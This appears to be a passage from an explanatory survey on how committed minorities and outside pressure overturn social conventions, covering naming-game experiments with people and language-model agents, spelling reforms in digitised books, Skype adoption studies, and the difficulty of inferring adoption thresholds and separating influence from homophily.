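| People naming a face | between 21% and 25% |
| Language-model agents in groups of 24 or 48 | 0% to 67% |
| 10,000 simulated agents, well mixed (medians by model and direction) | 0.2% to 44% |
| 10,000 simulated agents on a network with hubs (medians) | 3% to 35%, depending on position |

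Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the critical mass rises with the number of names players remember, from about 11% for four names to 20% for eight and 40% for a hundred. Remembering more names thus has the same effect as sampling more neighbours.

The critical mass also depends strongly on payoffs. When players remember twelve names, a minority of less than 10% is enough if matching on the new name pays twice as much as matching on the old one. If the old name pays twice as much, the balance equation gives a critical mass of about 43%. Centola and colleagues describe the minority needed to overcome a preference for the old name as only marginally larger, which is true for a weak preference but not for a twofold difference in payoffs.

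The planted players in these experiments never wavered, but real activists differ in how committed they are. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the critical mass in the naming game can range from 10% to 40% when commitment is uneven.

An established convention can have an advantage that does not come from payoffs. Llama 3.1 agents earned the same points for Q and M, yet one convention collapsed without any opposition while the other withstood a committed minority of more than a third. Measuring the threshold in only one direction would therefore give a badly wrong estimate for the other.

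Who meets whom can affect the result as much as any other factor. On a network with hubs, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical mass of 3% when the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. A few conventions were overturned only when every agent was stubborn. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a simulation on a recorded social network of 327 people in which one stubborn agent overturned a convention. The agents met in groups, which did not always settle on a name even when they could have.

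The effect of sparse networks varies with the language model behind the agents. Passaro and colleagues placed stubborn agents at random in well-mixed populations and in sparse networks where everyone has four neighbours. For the convention that usually wins, the median critical mass fell from 29% in well-mixed populations to 13% in sparse networks with Phi-4 agents, but rose from 24% to 31% with Llama 3.1 agents.

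The network can determine whether a population forms a convention for a minority to overturn. Large well-mixed populations of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but they always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours. When the simulation kept reshuffling the neighbours, the populations again failed to agree.

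## Records of real conventions changing under outside pressure

Laboratory experiments last minutes or hours, but books and online services record how real populations changed over years or centuries, sometimes after an authority told everyone to change. These records don't include people's biases or thresholds, so researchers have to infer them from who changed and when. In this section, −1 means keeping the old convention or not using a service, and +1 means adopting the new convention or using the service.

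### Spelling and word choice in two centuries of books

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, followed 2,541 changes in written English and Spanish from 1800 to 2008, using Google's collection of about five million digitised books. They compared three groups:

- 23 Spanish spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy changed in 1815, 1884, 1911 or 1954, such as *quando* ("when") to *cuando*;
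- 900 British spellings that gave way to American ones in American books, such as *centre* to *center*, with support from dictionaries and other informal authorities;
- 1,618 changes that Amato and colleagues class as unregulated. In 1,571 Spanish verbs, the past subjunctive ending -ra gained ground on -se. Another 46 cases are American expressions that replaced British ones, such as *garbage* for *rubbish*. The last is the Spanish adverb *solo* ("only"), which gained an accent.

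An academy's rules are a clear case of a common bias because they apply to every writer at once. After a reform, the old spelling declined abruptly. The change took about as long after 1815 (59 books in the data) as after 1954 (2,774 books). American spellings spread more gradually and at different times for different words. *Behavior* overtook *behaviour* almost a century before *behaviors* overtook *behaviours*. Most unregulated changes were slower still. The ending -ra, for example, rose from about 20% of uses in the early nineteenth century to about 80% two hundred years later.

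Amato and colleagues fitted one simple model to all three groups. A share c of each year's writers is committed to one form. Among the others, a share γ follows the authority, and the rest copy a form at random from what is already in print. If the authority backs +1 and the committed writers keep −1, the share n of +1 develops as

n(t+1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ) n(t) + (1 − c)γ.

For unregulated changes, the authority is neutral, so half of its followers choose each form, and the committed writers favour +1. In both versions, the gap between n and its final level is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 − γ) every year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted values.

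| Change | Follow the authority (γ) | Committed (c) | Final share of +1 | Years for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy reforms | 20% | 0.6%, to the old form | 97% | 3 |
| American spellings | 2% | 0.3%, to the old form | 87% | 30 |
| *Sólo* | 0.3% | 2%, to the new form | 94% | 30 |
| Ending -ra | almost 0 | 0.5%, to the new form | 100% | 140 |
| American expressions | almost 0 | 0.2%, to the new form | 100% | 350 |

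The evidence that academies speed up change is strong, because the dates of the reforms are known independently of the data. But the new spellings already made up 42% of uses on average in the year of the reform, so the academy may partly have confirmed changes that were under way. The American spellings have no reform dates, so Amato and colleagues aligned the curves at the year each American spelling overtook the British one.

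The causes of these changes are less certain than their speeds. *Sólo* spread as fast as the American spellings, and its values of c and γ are the same two numbers swapped. Since both enter the yearly factor in the same way, we cannot tell from speed alone whether 2% of writers obeyed an authority or 2% were committed. The researchers relied on history to decide whether an authority or a committed minority drove each change, but for *sólo* even the history is ambiguous, because the academy added it to its dictionary in 1956. Earlier studies of Spanish speakers provide some separate evidence of commitment for the verb endings. They found that speakers who alternate between the endings mostly prefer -se, while users of -ra tend to keep to it.

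The model has no network and no thresholds. Writers who copy follow the voter rule, under which even a tiny committed share wins if nobody opposes it. So the small values of c do not contradict the much larger critical masses found in experiments. A threshold model could also explain the academy's success. If a reform made every writer stubborn towards +1, and writers reconsidered their spelling every four or five years on average, the old form would disappear at about the observed speed.

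Word counts are also an imperfect record of people's choices, because some of the apparent persistence of old spellings comes from reprints and historical works. For example, a collection of documents on a revolution of 1809, published in 1954, contains *quando*. Amato and colleagues studied only conventions that did change, so their data cannot be used to estimate how often outside pressure fails.

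### Abrupt and gradual starts

An outside push can work from the first day, while imitation needs people to imitate. Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, used this difference to estimate which of the two drove a change. They started from the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread. If ρ is the share in +1, then

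dρ/dt = (a + bρ)(1 − ρ),

where a is the strength of the outside push and b the strength of imitation. With a push alone, change is fastest at the start. With imitation alone, it starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again, which gives an S-shaped curve.

The change in German spelling is consistent with outside pressure alone. A reform in 1901 replaced *ss* with *ß* in many words, and another in 1996 moved many words the other way. After both reforms, the share of the old spelling halved about every three years, much as it did in Spain. A strong enough authority can therefore reverse a convention that an earlier reform established. This does not test for hysteresis, because the second reform pushed for the opposite change rather than just withdrawing the first.

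Imitation seems to have mattered more for Russian names in English and German texts, where endings such as *-off* and *-ow* gave way to *-ov*. That change began around 1900, half a century before the first international agreement on the subject. Imitation also fits most of the English verbs in the study better. For *spilled*, which replaced *spilt*, the fitted values are a = 0.001 and b = 0.030. In the Bass model, the share of adoptions due to the outside push is (a/b) ln((a + b)/a), or about 11% here.

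Ghanbarnejad and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated populations, where they knew what share of adoptions outside pressure had caused. In a threshold model with an average of four neighbours per player, that share was 35%, yet a model with only outside pressure fitted clearly better than one with only imitation. Two finer methods estimated the share at 31% and 35%, but the more accurate one is very sensitive to noise, and its results for most of the real words were too uncertain to use.

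Even a perfect estimate of this kind would miss part of a bias's effect, because the methods count as outside influence only the rate at which people adopt when nobody else has. A bias too weak to make anyone stubborn lowers players' thresholds, but it doesn't make anyone switch while all their neighbours are in −1. The methods would therefore count every later adoption that this bias makes possible as imitation.

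### How Skype spread

Online services record who is in contact with whom, which books do not. Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2014), in *Complex contagion process in spreading of online innovation*, studied people who opened accounts with the internet telephone service Skype between 2003 and 2011. They measured three things:

- People with no contacts already on Skype joined at a rate that became roughly constant after an initial period. In 23 of the 34 countries studied, the data ended before the rate had settled.
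- The probability of joining rose roughly in proportion to the share of a person's contacts who had already joined. To obtain this result, the researchers subtracted the pattern that remained when they shuffled the joining dates at random.
- People left at a constant rate, whether or not their contacts had left.

The voter rule predicts a proportional rise, but thresholds can produce one too. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people willing to join rises in proportion to the share who have joined, even though each person switches at a single point.

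Karsai and colleagues fitted a model with these features to the first five years of data and used it to predict the next year and a half. The predictions were close to the actual rates in all 34 countries. This supports describing whole countries with a constant outside push combined with influence, but it does not show how individuals decide.

A second study, *Local cascades induced global contagion* (Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2016), examined paid Skype services. Fewer than 6% of users bought the main one, credit for calling ordinary telephones, in about seven years. Buyers with no contacts who had already bought it arrived at a nearly constant rate. Growth accelerated because of buyers with two or more such contacts.

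The researchers explained this with a threshold model in which some people never buy and the rest buy either spontaneously or once enough of their contacts have.

| | Phone credit | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 89 months | 42 months |
| Measured: spontaneous buyers per month | 0.019% of users | 0.012% of users |
| Measured: average share of contacts who bought first | 19% | 6.3% |
| Inferred: people who never buy | 73% | 93% |

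The researchers estimated the share of people who never buy by adjusting it until the largest connected group of buyers in the model matched the real one. For phone credit, the model also reproduced how fast purchases grew and how far they spread from each spontaneous buyer. But the figure of 73% of users who would never buy is still an estimate, because a person with a very high threshold looks the same in the data as one who will never buy. The researchers could measure thresholds only for buyers, and assumed that everyone else willing to buy had a similar range of thresholds. If the others had higher thresholds, the true share of people who never buy could be smaller.

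Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015) analysed the same kind of model theoretically in *Kinetics of social contagion*. Players never return to −1, so everyone who can adopt eventually does, as with the one-sided push described earlier. How fast adoption spreads depends strongly on how many players never adopt. In their main example, players have seven neighbours on average and a threshold of 20%, and each has a 0.05% chance of adopting spontaneously per step. Adoption grows quickly if fewer than about 70% of players never adopt, and slowly otherwise.

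A rough calculation shows why adoption slows. A player with seven neighbours needs two of them in +1. If half of all players never adopt, an average of 3.5 neighbours can adopt. If 80% never adopt, only 1.4 can, so many players can adopt only spontaneously. At the rate in this example, spontaneous adoption alone would take about 1,400 steps to reach half of the willing players. The slowdown begins well before about 86% of players never adopt, the point at which stubborn players cut the willing ones off from each other.

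### Why recorded thresholds are too high

The second Skype study took a buyer's threshold to be the share of contacts who had bought earlier. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows why this method tends to overestimate thresholds. Suppose three people are all friends with each other. The first will adopt without anyone else, and the other two will each adopt once one friend has. After the first adopts, one of the others follows. By the time the last person adopts, both friends have already adopted, so a researcher would record a threshold of two instead of one.

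In larger networks, the error can completely hide the true distribution of thresholds. Berry and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone except the initial adopters had a threshold of 20%, but the recorded thresholds were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%.

Researchers can narrow the error by also recording when people were active but did not adopt, which gives a lower limit for each threshold. Berry and colleagues did this for 50 hashtags on Twitter, treating each tweet as a moment when the user could have adopted. The threshold was uncertain for 21% of adoptions by users who had seen a contact use the hashtag. For 19 of the 50 hashtags, a second adopting contact seemed to make adoption more likely under one limit and less likely under the other.

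In the study of paid services, Karsai and colleagues acknowledge that their recorded thresholds are at or above the true ones. They expect the error to be small because so few users bought anything. But 19% of the average buyer's contacts had already bought, over three times the share among all users. Buyers thus tended to be connected to each other, so several of a person's contacts may buy before that person next considers buying. Another error may lower the recorded thresholds, because the researchers divided by all the contacts a user had by 2011, including any the user met after buying.

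### Similar friends and shared pressure

Even exact thresholds would not prove that people influenced each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two other reasons friends behave alike. People tend to befriend those who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and friends are often exposed to the same outside events. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of two friends who jump off a bridge. The second may be copying the first, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

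Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on friendships and behaviour alone cannot separate influence from homophily if an unrecorded trait affects both. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem, because a friend's earlier behaviour is also a clue to the trait the two friends share. Researchers would need to measure the traits that lead people to become friends, or those that affect their behaviour, or make strong assumptions.

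Outside pressure on a whole group can look like members influencing each other. Suppose an academy's spelling reform persuades all writers, who ignore each other but switch at different times because they reconsider their spelling at random moments. The first to switch sees nobody else using the new form, and the last sees everyone else using it. A researcher who took the share of others already using the new form as each writer's threshold would record thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, although no writer has a threshold.

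Karsai and colleagues tried to rule out homophily in their study of paid services by shuffling the purchase dates among buyers. They reasoned that if friends bought only because they were alike, the order of their purchases would be random, and shuffling would change little. Shuffling greatly increased the number of people who bought before any of their contacts, so they concluded that influence was important.

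However, the test can give the same result without any influence between friends. Suppose there are two groups, and everyone has five friends in their own group and one in the other. An advertising campaign reaches the first group earlier, so all its members buy before anyone in the second. Within each group, people buy in random order. On average, one in six members of the first group buys before all of their friends, and nobody in the second group does, which makes one in twelve overall. Shuffling the dates raises this to one in seven. The same would happen without a campaign if one group tended to take up new products earlier.

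Several causes often act together. In March 2013, three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. State and Adamic found in *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement* that most of them had seen several friends do so first, as a threshold model predicts. But demographics and how readily a person changed their picture in general also affected who changed theirs.

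Researchers can avoid these problems by controlling what people see. Berry and colleagues point to experiments on social media in which researchers choose how many adopting friends to show each person. If they choose at random, people who see many adopters are on average no different from those who see few, and both groups are exposed to the same outside pressure. Any difference in how often they adopt must then come from how many adopting friends they were shown.
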